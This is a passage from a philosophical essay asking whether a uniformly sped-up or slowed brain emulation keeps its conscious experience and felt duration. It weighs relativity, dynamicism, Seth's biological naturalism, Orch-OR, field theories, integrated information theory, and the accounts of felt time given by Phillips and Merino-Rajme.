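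The Churchlands agree with Searle that his room doesn't understand Chinese, and they doubt that classical rule-following programs have the right architecture for a mind, but they don't blame slowness. Searle had also imagined a gymnasium full of people connected as a neural network. The Churchlands calculate that a version with one person per neuron and a child running messages for each synapse would need at least 10¹⁴ people, the population of over 10,000 Earths. They write that if someone assembled it and copied the human pathways faithfully, it would be a large, slow, oddly made but still functional brain, and the default assumption should be that it would think. They add that this isn't guaranteed, since their theory of how brains work may be wrong.

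Dennett (1987) argues in *Fast Thinking* that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening in time to act on it isn't practically intelligent. He compares two machines that run the same program, one of them a million times slower. Only the fast one can steer a body through the world, and he thinks we could call it a mind and withhold the word from the slow one for that reason. But he denies that "intrinsic" speed above some critical level has any mysterious effect. In a universe where the relevant events unfolded a hundred times more slowly, he says, an intelligence could slow down by the same factor "without any loss", which is a closed uniform speed change. However, Dennett is discussing intelligence, and he expressly leaves the full treatment of consciousness for another occasion.

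Block, Searle, Hofstadter, the Churchlands and Dennett disagree about much else, and all agree that a slow system can have a mind. Their agreement is some evidence for the view, since Block and Searle are two of functionalism's best-known critics. But each spent only a few sentences on the question, and none was considering a worked-out theory of consciousness in which real timing plays a part.

### The traveller whose brain runs slow

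Physics seems to supply a real example of a slowed brain. According to special relativity, a clock that moves past us at speed $v$ runs slow by our clocks, by the factor

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. At 87% of the speed of light, $\gamma$ is about 2. At 99.99995%, it is 1,000. Everything aboard a spaceship slows by this factor, including the passengers' brains, so a passenger on the faster ship would take almost three days by our clocks to hear a four-minute song. She would notice nothing odd, because the laws of physics are the same for her as for us. If a brain can run a thousand times slower with no effect on experience, why worry about an emulation at $k = 0.001$?

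But no process on the ship has slowed down by the ship's own clock. If one of the passenger's neurons has a time constant of 20 ms, a clock in her cabin still measures 20 ms, whereas a clock next to the slowed emulation's hardware measures 20 seconds. An emulation running at ordinary speed aboard the ship would have $k = 1$ for the whole voyage, because the clock beside its hardware travels with it. If a theory holds that experience requires certain processes to finish within so many milliseconds, those milliseconds would naturally be measured by a clock that travels with the brain. Similarly, a radioactive sample on the ship decays more slowly by our clocks but keeps its usual half-life by the ship's clock. On such a theory, the passenger's experience would be normal, but the slowed emulation could still have none.

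Relativity has also been used in a different argument, about the amount of experience. In Tomasik's thread, one contributor pointed out that an AI might run faster than a human from one point of reference and slower from another. He argued that if we add up experience by "objective" time, the total depends on the observer, whereas subjective time gives everyone the same total. Tomasik agreed that only subjective time matters, because time is relevant only for what a brain can do in it. Mogensen considers the related idea that relativity leaves pains with no objective duration.

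But a clock that travels with the subject records her *proper time* between the start and end of a pain, and observers moving at different speeds all calculate the same value for it. Someone who thinks that the amount of experience depends on objective duration can use proper time as the measure, so the total doesn't depend on the observer. The passenger's proper time agrees with the time that her brain's processes keep, so we can't learn from her case which of the two matters. In an emulation at $k = 0.001$ they differ by a factor of a thousand.

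## The case that real timing matters to experience

The traveller's clocks slow down along with her brain, so we can't infer from her case what a brain would experience if it ran slow relative to the clock beside it. According to *timing-dependent theories* of mind, the real durations or rates of physical processes help determine experience. These theories give reasons to expect that a brain slowed in this way would have different experiences, or none.

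Their defenders tend to combine two claims. The *speed claim* is that a uniform speed change alters experience. The *software claim* is that a digital computer lacks something that experience needs, however fast it runs. The software claim may be true, but it doesn't support the speed claim. If no program can feel anything, the emulated woman doesn't experience the music even at $k = 1$, so speeding her up can't alter her experience.

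Two test cases help separate the claims. In one, an ordinary computer runs the emulation at $k = 10$. In the other, engineers build an *accelerated copy*, a physical duplicate of the brain in which real charges still cross real membranes but everything happens ten times faster. A theory supports the speed claim only if it implies that the accelerated copy's experience would differ from the original's, which requires experience to depend on absolute rates, such as 40 cycles per second by the wall clock. On a theory that makes experience depend only on ratios, such as six fast cycles for every slow one, the copy has the same experience as the original, because speeding everything up by the same factor doesn't change the ratios.

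### Minds in real time

Tim van Gelder and Robert Port made the best-known complaint about timing in *Mind as Motion*, a 1995 collection of papers. They objected that programs leave out how long each state of a mind lasts, and wanted cognitive scientists to model the mind with differential equations instead, an approach known as dynamicism. Mogensen quotes their demand that an adequate theory describe both which processes occur and "how those processes unfold in time."

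In *The Place of Time in Cognition* (2004), Daniel Weiskopf distinguishes two ideas in van Gelder and Port's slogan that cognitive processes "always unfold in real time". One is that a mind changes continuously, so that it is in a distinct cognitive state at practically every instant. Van Gelder and Port think this follows because minds run on biological hardware. Weiskopf disagrees. In a fraction of a second, transmitter molecules drift further across a synapse and a spike travels part of the way down a fibre, but these changes need not alter what the person is thinking. Even if every mental state is a physical state, many physical states may correspond to one mental state.

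If the continuity idea is right, it supports only the software claim. A simulation with a 0.1 ms step skips the states between steps at any speed. The accelerated copy has the history $x(kt)$, so it passes through the same continuum of states as the original.

The other idea, which Weiskopf finds much less controversial, is that a system's performance depends on how long it stays in each state and how quickly it moves to the next. A listener, for example, has to finish parsing one sentence before the next one arrives. But she only needs to be fast relative to the speaker, and in a closed emulation the speaker speeds up too.

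One experiment that dynamicists like seems to show that rate itself can matter. The neuroscientist Scott Kelso asked people to wag both index fingers in time with a metronome. At slow rates they could keep the fingers in step or alternate them. Above a certain rate, alternation broke down and the fingers fell into step. The standard model, by Haken, Kelso and Bunz, describes the phase difference $\phi$ between the fingers:

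$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = -a\sin\phi - 2b\sin 2\phi$$

Alternation ($\phi = \pi$) is stable only if $b/a$ is greater than 1/4, and the ratio falls as the metronome speeds up. If the metronome, the fingers and the brain all ran ten times faster, $a$ and $b$ would both be ten times larger, so $b/a$ would stay the same and the fingers would alternate just as well. The critical rate would be ten times higher in beats per second, but the same relative to the speed of the fingers and brain. So the experiment shows that a movement can be too fast relative to the speed of the body making it.

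The equations that dynamicists favour are also compatible with preservation. If the original obeys $dx/dt = F(x)$, a copy running ten times faster obeys $dx/dt = 10F(x)$. Dynamicists mostly explain thinking by the shape of a system's path through its possible states, including the stable points that attract it, and that shape is the same for both. A strict dynamicist could still insist that the two equations describe different minds. Van Gelder later stated the view as the hypothesis that cognitive agents are dynamical systems and that scientists can understand them as such, and the copy is as much a dynamical system as the original.

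Van Gelder and Port also thought it "futile" to add timing to a model that has none. Mogensen lists Andy Clark, Weiskopf and Gualtiero Piccinini among the philosophers who reject this claim. In Weiskopf's version, a modeller specifies how long the brain takes over each basic operation, and the program then predicts how long processes take as well as the order of their steps. Dynamicists object that the modeller can choose whatever numbers fit the data. Weiskopf answers that other experiments on the same operations, and measurements of neurons, restrict the choice. He adds that the same objection applies to one of van Gelder's own main examples, Decision Field Theory, a model of how people choose between options. It includes a parameter $h$ for the time it takes to compare one pair of possible consequences, and its designers set $h$ by fitting data.

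This reply defends computational models against the charge that they can't predict durations. It doesn't settle whether durations matter to experience, because a modeller can assign one set of times to the original brain and another to the accelerated copy. Weiskopf himself sides with the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who holds that duration is a property of the physical event, not of the type of mental event it realizes. Dividing 256 by 16 always takes some time, but no particular duration is part of what it is to do that division. If hearing a song is like long division in this respect, speed makes no difference to the experience. A timing-dependent theorist would deny that it is, and long division may well be a poor guide to experiences such as pain.

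According to Weiskopf, Clark conceded that the timing of neural activity could help determine which representation a brain state carries, so that a rhythm might itself be a kind of symbol. In that case, an emulation that got the rhythms wrong would have the wrong thoughts. An accelerated copy would still have the right thoughts if the brain distinguishes rhythms by their relation to one another, as it must, because nothing inside the brain has access to a clock outside it.

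### Decay, diffusion and rhythm

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them, partly because computation does not depend on real time. He defends this view, which he calls biological naturalism, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). There he suggests that brains might depend on things a Turing machine lacks, including continuous electromagnetic fields, fine-grained timing and freely diffusing transmitters. Nathan Gardels, in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* (2026), quotes a later essay by Seth, *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*. In it, Seth writes that "a microsecond or a million years" could pass between two steps of an algorithm and it would still be the same computation, whereas a living thing cannot escape time because it must keep resisting decay.

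Most of this supports the software claim. Seth argues that simulating a process is generally different from bringing it about. A simulated rainstorm, for example, gets nothing wet. On his view, a simulated brain is sure to be conscious only if computation is enough for consciousness, which he doubts. This doubt applies equally at every speed, including $k = 1$.

The argument from decay looks more like an argument about speed. Proteins wear out and membranes leak, and a cell survives only if its repairs keep up with the damage. But this depends only on the rate of repair relative to the rate of damage. If an accelerated copy runs everything ten times faster, it wears out and repairs itself ten times faster, so it stays just as healthy. Slowing a real brain is riskier, because the warmth of the room would keep shaking its molecules at the usual rate. If its repairs ran a thousand times slower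 while the damage continued at full speed, the brain would die. That would end the woman's experience, but only because engineers had slowed part of the system and left the rest alone, as they did with the neuron and its fibres.

Other philosophers dispute how much of Seth's case depends on life. Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If he is right, an electronic device with continuous voltages might have some of them. Giulio Ruffini, in *Computation & Consciousness*, thinks the whole dispute rests on an ambiguity in the word "computation". Neither point is directly about speed, but Kleiner's matters for accelerated copies because they would have to be made of something other than ordinary cells.

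Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, doubts that anything very different from a brain could work like one. She argues that the brain's chemistry is too tangled up with its signalling for engineers to reproduce the signalling alone. This is a separate doubt from whether a machine that did everything a brain does would feel anything. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, points out that anyone who thinks ordinary computers could never match a conscious animal's abilities must think they could never match a frog's, if frogs are conscious. He thinks computers might match such abilities. Cao doubts that other materials could have the brain's organization, but she notes that her argument is compatible with Chalmers's principle that the same organization brings the same experience. So she gives no reason to think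 that an accelerated copy would lose its experience, if one could exist.

Cao does think that speed matters. She writes that the function of many mental states depends on response speeds and on the right coupling in time with the environment or with other processes. Coupling between a brain's own processes is a matter of ratios. (Coupling with the environment raises separate problems, which arise only if the emulation is open.)

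Nitric oxide, one of Cao's examples, shows how hard these ratios would be to preserve in a physical copy. Neurons release this gas as a signal, and it spreads straight through cell membranes. With a commonly used diffusion coefficient of about 3,300 square micrometres per second, its molecules typically travel about 140 micrometres in one second and about 45 in a tenth of a second. If engineers sped up the neurons tenfold but not the gas, the signal would reach only about a thirtieth of the usual volume of tissue in one second of the copy's time, and many neurons that should receive it would not. The engineers would need a gas that spreads ten times faster. In software the problem disappears because the diffusion coefficient is a number in the model and scales with everything else.

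Seth gives another example, a study by Chintaluri and Vogels suggesting that some spikes protect neurons from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. If so, a neuron's firing depends on its metabolism as well as its inputs. An accelerated copy that burned fuel ten times faster would need and produce such spikes ten times as often. An emulation without metabolism would leave them out at any speed.

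If Cao is right, emulations are also more likely to be slow. She notes that simulating two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. If engineers had to include chemistry at that level for a whole brain, $k$ would be far lower than for existing brain simulations. Someone who agrees with Cao about the detail a brain requires could therefore care a great deal about whether extreme slowness destroys experience.

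The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith puts more weight on electricity. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* (2025), he welcomes Seth's biological approach but thinks Seth is probably wrong to rely on the brain's predictions. Elsewhere, he has argued that experience involves the large-scale electrical rhythms that spread through brain tissue and influence the cells that produce them. According to Seth, Godfrey-Smith also argues that replacing neurons with chips would inevitably change the brain's internal workings, because metabolism, fields and fine timing all affect neural activity.

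Godfrey-Smith's view supports the software claim, because a program that calculates a rhythm does not produce one in the computer's circuits. An accelerated copy does have the rhythms. If a brain has a rhythm of 6 cycles per second that carries a faster one of 42, a copy running ten times faster has rhythms of 60 and 420, still with seven fast cycles inside each slow one. The speedup matters only if a rhythm's absolute frequency is important in itself, and neither the rhythms' influence on the cells nor their coordination of distant regions makes it so. BrainScaleS is an intermediate case. Its voltages are real, and at its usual speed a rhythm of 40 cycles per second would become one of 400,000, but its circuits aren't surrounded by the conducting fluid through which brain rhythms spread.

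Georg Northoff, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist, builds a theory of consciousness on the brain's intrinsic timescales. The level of activity in a brain region partly predicts its level a moment later. Researchers often measure how long this predictability lasts by the *autocorrelation window*, the delay at which the activity's correlation with its own past falls to one half. Windows tend to be short in sensory regions and long in regions that combine information over longer periods. Northoff and his colleagues have reported that the windows lengthen under anaesthesia and in deep sleep. This could be taken to suggest that a brain with slow timescales is unconscious, which would count against an emulation at $k = 0.001$ being conscious.

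In a uniform copy, every window $W$ becomes $W/k$. With $k = 10$, a 50 ms window in a sensory region and a 200 ms window in another region become 5 ms and 20 ms. The ratio is still 4, and the regions keep the same order from fast to slow. Anaesthetics are poor evidence about a uniform slowdown, because they lengthen the windows while leaving other processes, such as conduction along fibres, roughly as fast as before. Northoff also emphasizes how well the brain's timescales match those of its surroundings, but a closed emulation preserves that match too.

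### A collapse time fixed by gravity

The theory of orchestrated objective reduction, by the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, is the clearest case of a theory with its own absolute clock. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of two locations at once. Penrose proposed that a superposition of two arrangements of mass is unstable and collapses into one of them after a time of roughly

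$$\tau \approx \frac{\hbar}{E_G}$$

where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant and $E_G$ measures the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the two arrangements. The more mass there is in superposition, and the further apart its two positions, the sooner it collapses. Penrose and Hameroff hold that superpositions form in microtubules, the tiny protein tubes inside neurons, and that each suitably organized collapse is a moment of experience. In an early version of the theory, a collapse took about 25 ms, to match brain rhythms of 40 cycles per second. This requires an $E_G$ of about $4 \times 10^{-33}$ joules, which they estimated would involve some 20 billion molecules of the protein tubulin.

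They think ordinary software has no experience at any speed, because a conventional computer has no organized collapses of this kind. Penrose also argues that conscious thought involves something no algorithm can do, which leads them to the same conclusion about software.

Suppose the accelerated copy's microtubules contain the same masses, displaced by the same distances. Then $E_G$ is the same, so by the formula each collapse still takes 25 ms by the wall clock while everything else runs ten times faster. One collapse spans 250 ms of the copy's time. The original brain has 240 × 40 = 9,600 moments of experience during the four-minute song, while the copy hears the song in 24 seconds and has only 24 × 40 = 960.

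The engineers could restore the number of moments by making $E_G$ ten times larger, for example by putting 200 billion tubulin molecules into superposition instead of 20 billion. The collapse would then take 2.5 ms, and the copy would have 9,600 moments again. But Hameroff has linked a larger $E_G$ with more intense experience, and if he is right, the song might be overwhelming. Either way the copy's experience differs from the original's, so the theory supports the speed claim. A uniform speed change is impossible if the copy keeps the same superpositions, because $\hbar$ and the strength of gravity are constants of nature.

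This support depends on the theory being right, which most physicists and neuroscientists doubt. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the warm, wet interior of a neuron would destroy such superpositions within about $10^{-13}$ seconds, far too soon for a 25 ms collapse. Hameroff and others disputed his assumptions and obtained 10 to 100 microseconds, which is still at least 250 times too short. They have proposed ways microtubules might protect superpositions for longer, but nobody has shown that this happens in a living brain on the scale the theory requires.

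### Fields and the speed of light

Electromagnetic field theories identify experience with the brain's electromagnetic field, or part of it, rather than with the activity of the neurons that generate it. Johnjoe McFadden, a molecular geneticist who defends one of the best-known versions, argues that neurons process information one signal at a time, while the field combines information from many neurons in a single physical thing. An ordinary computer also produces fields, but its designers try to stop them from affecting the calculation, and the pattern of those fields has nothing to do with the brain in the program. McFadden concludes, without referring to their speed, that conventional computers aren't conscious.

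In the accelerated copy, every electric current is ten times larger, and so is the magnetic field the currents produce. That field also changes ten times as quickly, so it induces an electric field a hundred times larger. The induced electric field in an ordinary brain is so tiny that even a hundredfold increase would leave it small.

Ten times as much current through the same salty fluid between the cells would make the main electric field ten times as strong. Fields of normal strength already affect neighbouring neurons slightly, so the stronger field would probably change which neurons fire, and the copy would no longer pass through the same states. To prevent this, the engineers would need a fluid that conducts ten times better. The electric field would then have the same strength and pattern as the original's at each corresponding moment, but would change ten times faster.

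Whether an accelerated copy has the same experience depends on which feature of the field the theorist thinks determines experience. If it is the field's pattern in space and the order in which patterns follow one another, the experience is the same. If a particular feeling goes with a particular frequency, as the colour of light does, the accelerated copy has different feelings. Both options are consistent with the claim that experience is a field, though the second is a natural choice because frequency is a physical property of a field.

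Speeding up the copy doesn't change the speed of light. Light crosses a head in about half a nanosecond, while a spike lasts about a millisecond, some two million times longer. At $k = 10$ the spike is still 200,000 times longer than the crossing, so the electromagnetic field throughout the head keeps up with the neurons for practical purposes. At $k = 1{,}000{,}000$, which Robin Hanson thought electronic components might permit, a spike would last about one nanosecond. The field of a brain-sized copy would then differ from the original's, because parts of it would lag behind the neurons that produce them. The ratio between spike and crossing time changes at every $k$, but the change only matters at enormous speeds. Making the copy smaller would also avoid the problem.

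### The grain at which causes work

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, explains experience in terms of causal structure. It holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts together constrain its past and future states in ways that the parts separately do not. Calculating $\Phi$, the theory's measure of this, requires the probability that each state of the system will lead to each possible state one time step later. The length of the step matters, because neurons that affect one another strongly over 50 ms may hardly do so over 1 ms. Tononi and his colleagues therefore look for the step at which the system's causal power over itself is greatest, and hold that experience occurs at that timescale. For the brain, they expect it to be tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

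This may look like an absolute duration, but the theory picks it by comparing different steps within the same system. If $P(\delta)$ is the original's table for a step of length $\delta$, the accelerated copy's table for a step of $\delta/k$ is the same:

$$P_k\!\left(\frac{\delta}{k}\right) = P(\delta)$$

The calculation of $\Phi$ uses the probabilities in the table, not the number of milliseconds, so it gives the same result for the copy. If $\Phi$ is highest for the original at steps of 100 ms, it is highest for the copy at steps of 10 ms, and the two have the same causal structure at those steps. This assumes that the copy is sped up uniformly at every scale, including the molecules. If its neurons worked by different chemistry, $\Phi$ might be highest at some smaller or briefer grain, and the theory would then assign the copy a different experience.

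Tononi and his colleagues analysed a simple computer simulating another small system. The computer reproduced the system's behaviour exactly, but its physical parts didn't have the same causal structure. On their theory, an ordinary computer running a brain emulation has practically no experience at any speed, though a machine whose physical parts were connected like neurons could have plenty.

| Theory | Accelerated copy at $k = 10$ | Ordinary computer at $k = 10$ |
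|---|---|---|
| Orchestrated reduction | Different experience, because the collapse time stays at 25 ms or $E_G$ has to grow (inferred from $\hbar/E_G$) | None, as at any speed (Penrose and Hameroff's own view) |
| Electromagnetic fields | Same if the field's pattern matters, different if its frequency does (inferred from electromagnetism) | None, as at any speed (McFadden's own view) |
| Integrated information | Same, with a grain one tenth as long (inferred from the definition of $\Phi$) | Practically none, as at any speed (Tononi and colleagues' own view) |

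A uniform speed change is easy only in software, where a programmer can run the same model on a slower or faster machine. These theories imply that software has little or no experience to change. The accelerated copy could have experience according to all of them, but it would be extremely difficult to build. This is probably one reason defenders of timing so rarely discuss speed separately.

### What it would take for milliseconds to matter

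A good argument for the speed claim doesn't depend on any one of these theories. Suppose every molecule in the woman's cup of coffee moved at a tenth of its speed, and the forces between molecules were a hundred times weaker, so that each molecule still followed the same path. The coffee would pass through the same arrangements in the same order, but it would not stay hot. Temperature depends on the molecules' average kinetic energy, which is proportional to the square of their speed, so coffee at 350 kelvin (77 °C) would fall to 3.5 kelvin (about −270 °C). If experience is a physical quantity in the brain, as temperature is in the coffee, then a change of speed could alter or destroy it in the same way.

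A defender of this view also needs an answer to the speed-switching argument, which depends on the assumption that an attentive person would notice a large change in her own experience. Seth mentions a possible answer when discussing neuron replacement. He cites the psychologists Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin for the point that a person's experience can change without her experiencing the change. They and others have shown that people can miss large changes in a scene. But people in those experiments usually miss the change because something interrupts their view or because they are attending to something else, and they see it easily once someone points it out. The woman in the kitchen would fail to notice however closely she listened and whatever hints she received. That is a much more serious failure, so the experiments help the defender less than they first appear to.

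Defenders of preservation can reply that the slowed coffee is cold only relative to things that haven't slowed. Inside the slowed kitchen, its heat has the same effects as before, so it would still melt slowed ice and scald a slowed tongue. Only a thermometer brought in from outside would show a lower temperature. If experience is like the effects of heat, the woman's experience survives the slowing. A theorist who thinks timing matters has to say that experience is like the temperature measured by the outside thermometer. That position is coherent, and the coffee example shows that physics contains quantities of this kind, but the example doesn't show that experience is one of them.

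Many thresholds that seem absolute also turn out to be ratios. A flame goes out if it burns too slowly, but only because it then makes heat more slowly than it loses heat to the air. If both slow by the same factor, the flame keeps burning. Similarly, Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed in 1990 that rhythms in the gamma band, around 40 cycles per second, were important for consciousness. One cycle at that rate lasts 25 ms, which is 1.25 time constants for a neuron with a time constant of 20 ms. All the evidence comes from brains running at about $k = 1$, where the two descriptions always agree, so it can't show whether the duration in milliseconds matters or only the ratio. Cooling a brain slows its neurons, but it can't settle the question either, because it slows some processes more than others.

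Absolute duration can matter to experience only if the brain's processes are fast or slow relative to something that doesn't speed up along with them. In Penrose and Hameroff's theory, $\hbar$ and gravity provide this standard. The speed of light provides another, though only at extreme speeds. Without such a constant, a theorist has to propose that experience simply requires a certain range of durations. For example, it might be a basic law that experience arises only from processes that take between 10 and 100 ms.

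It is possible that a law limits consciousness to creatures whose processes have durations within a certain range, but it would be odd that the range happened to include human brains. Neurons have the speed they do because of their chemistry and because faster animals catch more food and escape more predators. If creatures just outside the range would behave exactly as we do, natural selection could not have favoured durations inside it for producing experience. A defender of the law could reply that only creatures inside the range are conscious, so any creature with experiences must be inside it. That explains why we are inside the range, but it would still be luck that any animals are.

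The luck is less remarkable if the range is wider. Suppose it runs from a microsecond to an hour. A 25 ms process would stay within it after a tenfold speed-up, which shortens the process to 2.5 ms, and after a thousandfold slowdown, which stretches it to 25 seconds. It would also stay within the range at the ten-thousandfold speed-up of BrainScaleS, which shortens it to 2.5 microseconds. A speed-up of about a million, like Hanson's, would put it outside the range, at 25 nanoseconds.

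## What makes a stretch of experience feel long or short

Suppose the woman's experience survives the change of speed, and she hears the song in 24 seconds of laboratory time. Afterwards she will say that it lasted about four minutes, and the clock above the stove will show the same. Her belief about how long the song lasted is her *judged duration*. Whether the song also *felt* four minutes long is harder to say, because philosophers disagree about what such a feeling consists of.

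How long an experience feels is at least distinct from how long a person believes it lasted. In *The Fragmentation of Felt Time*, Merino-Rajme (2022) describes a commuter who spends an hour-long train ride absorbed in an hour-long song. The ride feels like twenty minutes, and it still does after the commuter looks at a watch and learns that an hour has passed. Mogensen cites experiments that point the same way. For tones of up to half a minute, people's reports that time was dragging or flying were unrelated to their estimates of how long the tones lasted, though the two were related for longer tones.

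### Faster moments and a faster universe

The embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer, in a lecture published in 1864, imagined beings whose moments pass faster or slower than ours. William James retold the idea in 1890. Suppose a creature could register 10,000 events in the second it takes us to register barely ten. If its life held as many impressions as ours, it could live a thousandth as long, less than a month. It would never see the seasons change, and the sun would seem to stand still. A creature with a thousand times fewer impressions per second than us would live a thousand times longer, and a year would seem as long to it as nine hours do to us. According to Mogensen, von Baer thought that consciousness is a succession of separate frames, and that their speed supplies "the basic standard by which we measure time in observing nature".

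Von Baer's creatures perceive our world, which runs at its usual speed, so their case resembles an open emulation. But his standard also applies to the closed kitchen. If the length of a song is the number of moments it fills, and the fast run contains the same moments as the original, then the song is as long for the woman in the fast run as in the original.

Henri Bergson drew the opposite conclusion in *Time and Free Will* (1889). He imagined that every motion in the universe became twice as fast. Astronomers would not have to change their formulas, he argued, because the $t$ in their equations only records which events coincide, such as a planet reaching a certain point and a clock reaching a certain hour, and all the coincidences would remain. But consciousness, even if it could not measure the change, would sense that less living than usual had taken place between sunrise and sunset.

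This is a closed uniform speed change on the largest possible scale, and it is hard to see how the woman could notice it. Her brain doubles in speed too, so she says nothing unusual at sunset. Bergson could hold that she notices because he didn't count consciousness among the motions that speed up. He thought of it as a continuous flow, or *durée*, which the philosopher Phillips describes in *The significance of temporal experience* as a unity in which each moment fuses with the next. In Bergson's example the world speeds up and this flow doesn't, so the woman is like someone watching a film at double speed. But if the state of the brain fixes the state of consciousness, nothing stays at the old speed to notice the change. And someone who agrees with Bergson has reason to doubt that an emulation is conscious at all.

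### Duration measured in thoughts

Most later theories place the standard inside the mind. Phillips (2012), in *Attention to the Passage of Time*, suggests that we sense how long an event lasts from how much conscious thinking goes on during it, including mental images and memories as well as words. Part of his evidence is a 1976 experiment by Hicks and colleagues, who asked people to deal cards for 42 seconds and then estimate the time. On average, those who dealt into one pile got through 75 cards and estimated 53 seconds, those who sorted by colour dealt 46 and estimated 43, and those who sorted by suit dealt 35 and estimated 31. Phillips argues that most of the work of sorting is unconscious, so a harder task involves fewer conscious decisions per second and the time seems shorter.

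The estimates fall as the decisions become scarcer, but not in proportion. They came to about 0.7 seconds per card for people who used one pile and about 0.9 for both groups of sorters. This shows how loosely the experiment measures the amount of conscious thinking, though it doesn't refute Phillips, who doesn't claim that people think only about the cards. He also acknowledges that psychologists have no clear way to measure that amount. The experiment records people's estimates, which are only indirect evidence of how long the 42 seconds felt.

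This problem of measurement disappears when we compare two runs of one emulation, because they contain the same thoughts. Whatever the right unit is, the number of units is the same. Psychologists' own favourite model, an internal clock that sends pulses through a gate to a counter, behaves in the same way. Let $r(t)$ be the rate at which the countable events occur, whether they are thoughts or pulses, and let $g(t)$ be the share of them that gets counted. The total for an event of length $T$ is

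$$N = \int_0^{T} r(t)\,g(t)\,dt$$

In the copy the events come $k$ times as fast, and the song ends $k$ times as soon:

$$N_k = \int_0^{T/k} k\,r(kt)\,g(kt)\,dt = N$$

Phillips notes that people can comfortably speak about four words per second. If the woman thought only in inner speech at that rate, she would think 960 words during the song in the original run. She would also think 960 words in the fast run, at 40 words per second for 24 seconds, and in the slow run, at about one word every four minutes for almost three days.

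Phillips (2013), in *Perceiving the Passing of Time*, discusses Christopher Peacocke's example of Speeded-Up Earth, a planet where everything happens twice as fast as it does here. Phillips holds that Oscar, who lives on Earth, and Fast Oscar, his counterpart on the faster planet, have identical awareness of duration. He compares them with Oscar and Big Oscar, who lives on a planet where everything is twice as large. Big Oscar's kitchen table looks the same size to him as Oscar's does to Oscar. Peacocke uses Speeded-Up Earth to argue the opposite, while Chalmers has expressed sympathy with Phillips's view.

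Phillips adds, crediting the philosopher Geoffrey Lee, that cases in which someone speeds up gradually without losing consciousness need more careful thought. Oscar and Fast Oscar have always lived at their own speeds, so neither has anything to compare, but a woman who goes from $k = 1$ to $k = 10$ halfway through a song can compare the second half with her memory of the first. On Phillips's account, she remembers how much thinking usually accompanies a verse, or a turn of the second hand on the stove clock. He argues that people judge durations in seconds and minutes by consulting stored standards of this sort, since experience itself gives them only relative durations. In a closed emulation the old standards still fit, so she would notice no difference.

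Merino-Rajme's objection to relative theories does not threaten this result. The objection is that if we heard only how long the notes of a song last relative to one another, we couldn't tell an hour-long song from the same song squeezed into fifteen minutes. We can tell them apart, so we must hear the notes against something that stays constant when the song is squeezed. Phillips can agree, because his listener can compare the notes with her own thoughts. In the closed kitchen, her thoughts are squeezed too, and only the clock in the laboratory stays constant.

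Valtteri Arstila defends a similar theory. Phillips seems to think that we are directly aware of the pace of our thoughts. On Arstila's account, as Mogensen explains it, we notice that pace through our interactions with the world, by registering how often we can shift attention, start a new action or react to something new. Phillips and Arstila both developed their ideas partly to explain why people in accidents say that time slowed down. The woman in the kitchen can shift her attention between the radio and the coffee as many times per verse as before, so Arstila's theory also implies that the song feels normal to her.

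### Counting units of experience

Merino-Rajme's own theory comes closer to von Baer's. We hear a doorbell's "ding-dong" as a single unit made of two successive sounds, but we don't hear a whole concert that way. In *Featured Philosop-her*, Merino-Rajme (2015) calls such a unit a quantum of experience and compares it to the specious present, the short stretch of time that seems to be experienced all at once. On this theory, the felt length of anything longer than a quantum is the number of quanta we seem to have noticed. For something that fits inside one quantum, Merino-Rajme (2014) says in *A Quantum Theory of Felt Duration* that the felt length is how much of the quantum it seems to take up.

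The theory is designed to explain why a three-hour party can feel as if it has only just started, even though each moment of it seems to have its normal length. Nobody at the party seems to talk fast, and a dropped glass doesn't seem to fall too quickly. Merino-Rajme proposes that the guests have as many quanta as usual but notice fewer of them, because the party takes up their attention, and that a boring film drags because people notice more of them.

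Suppose that one of the woman's quanta lasts half a second at ordinary speed and that she notices three out of every four. (Merino-Rajme's theory doesn't depend on these figures.) The four-minute song fills 480 quanta, and she notices 360. At $k = 10$ a quantum takes 50 ms by the wall clock, and at $k = 1/1000$ it takes 500 seconds, but she still has 480 quanta and notices 360. A drumbeat that seemed to take up a fifth of a quantum still does. In the slow run, a "ding-dong" that she hears as one tight unit takes more than eight minutes of laboratory time. It is still one quantum under the theory, because what makes something a quantum is how unified it feels, and relabelling time doesn't change that.

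Since it is natural to think that we are unaware of the quanta themselves, Mogensen suggests a variant in which felt duration is the number of quanta, not our impression of that number. The two versions agree about a uniform speed change but can differ when the change isn't fully uniform. On Penrose and Hameroff's theory, for example, a brain sped up tenfold with the same superpositions has only a tenth as many moments of experience. If those moments were the quanta, the song would feel a tenth as long on Mogensen's variant. It might not on Merino-Rajme's version, because an impression of number is plausibly a state of the brain, and the fast brain could still have the impression of a great many quanta, though that impression would be badly wrong.

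Under the quantum theory, then, speeding up an emulated brain preserves felt duration only if the quanta speed up with everything else. That is a reasonable assumption if the quanta depend on how long the brain takes to combine information, as the experiments on discrete perception suggest. But those experiments all concern brains running at ordinary speed.

### Whether an experience must last as long as it seems

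Theories that count something inside the mind all allow the clock time of an experience to vary while its felt duration stays fixed. Another idea ties the two together. If a singer holds a long note, it is natural to say that your experience of the note lasted as long as the note seemed to. Phillips calls this *matching*, and other philosophers call a more general form of it *mirroring*. On this view, an experience of something with a certain duration must itself have that duration. Nobody supposes that an experience of a red tomato must itself be red, but the view treats time as an exception because experiences occur in time and don't have colours.

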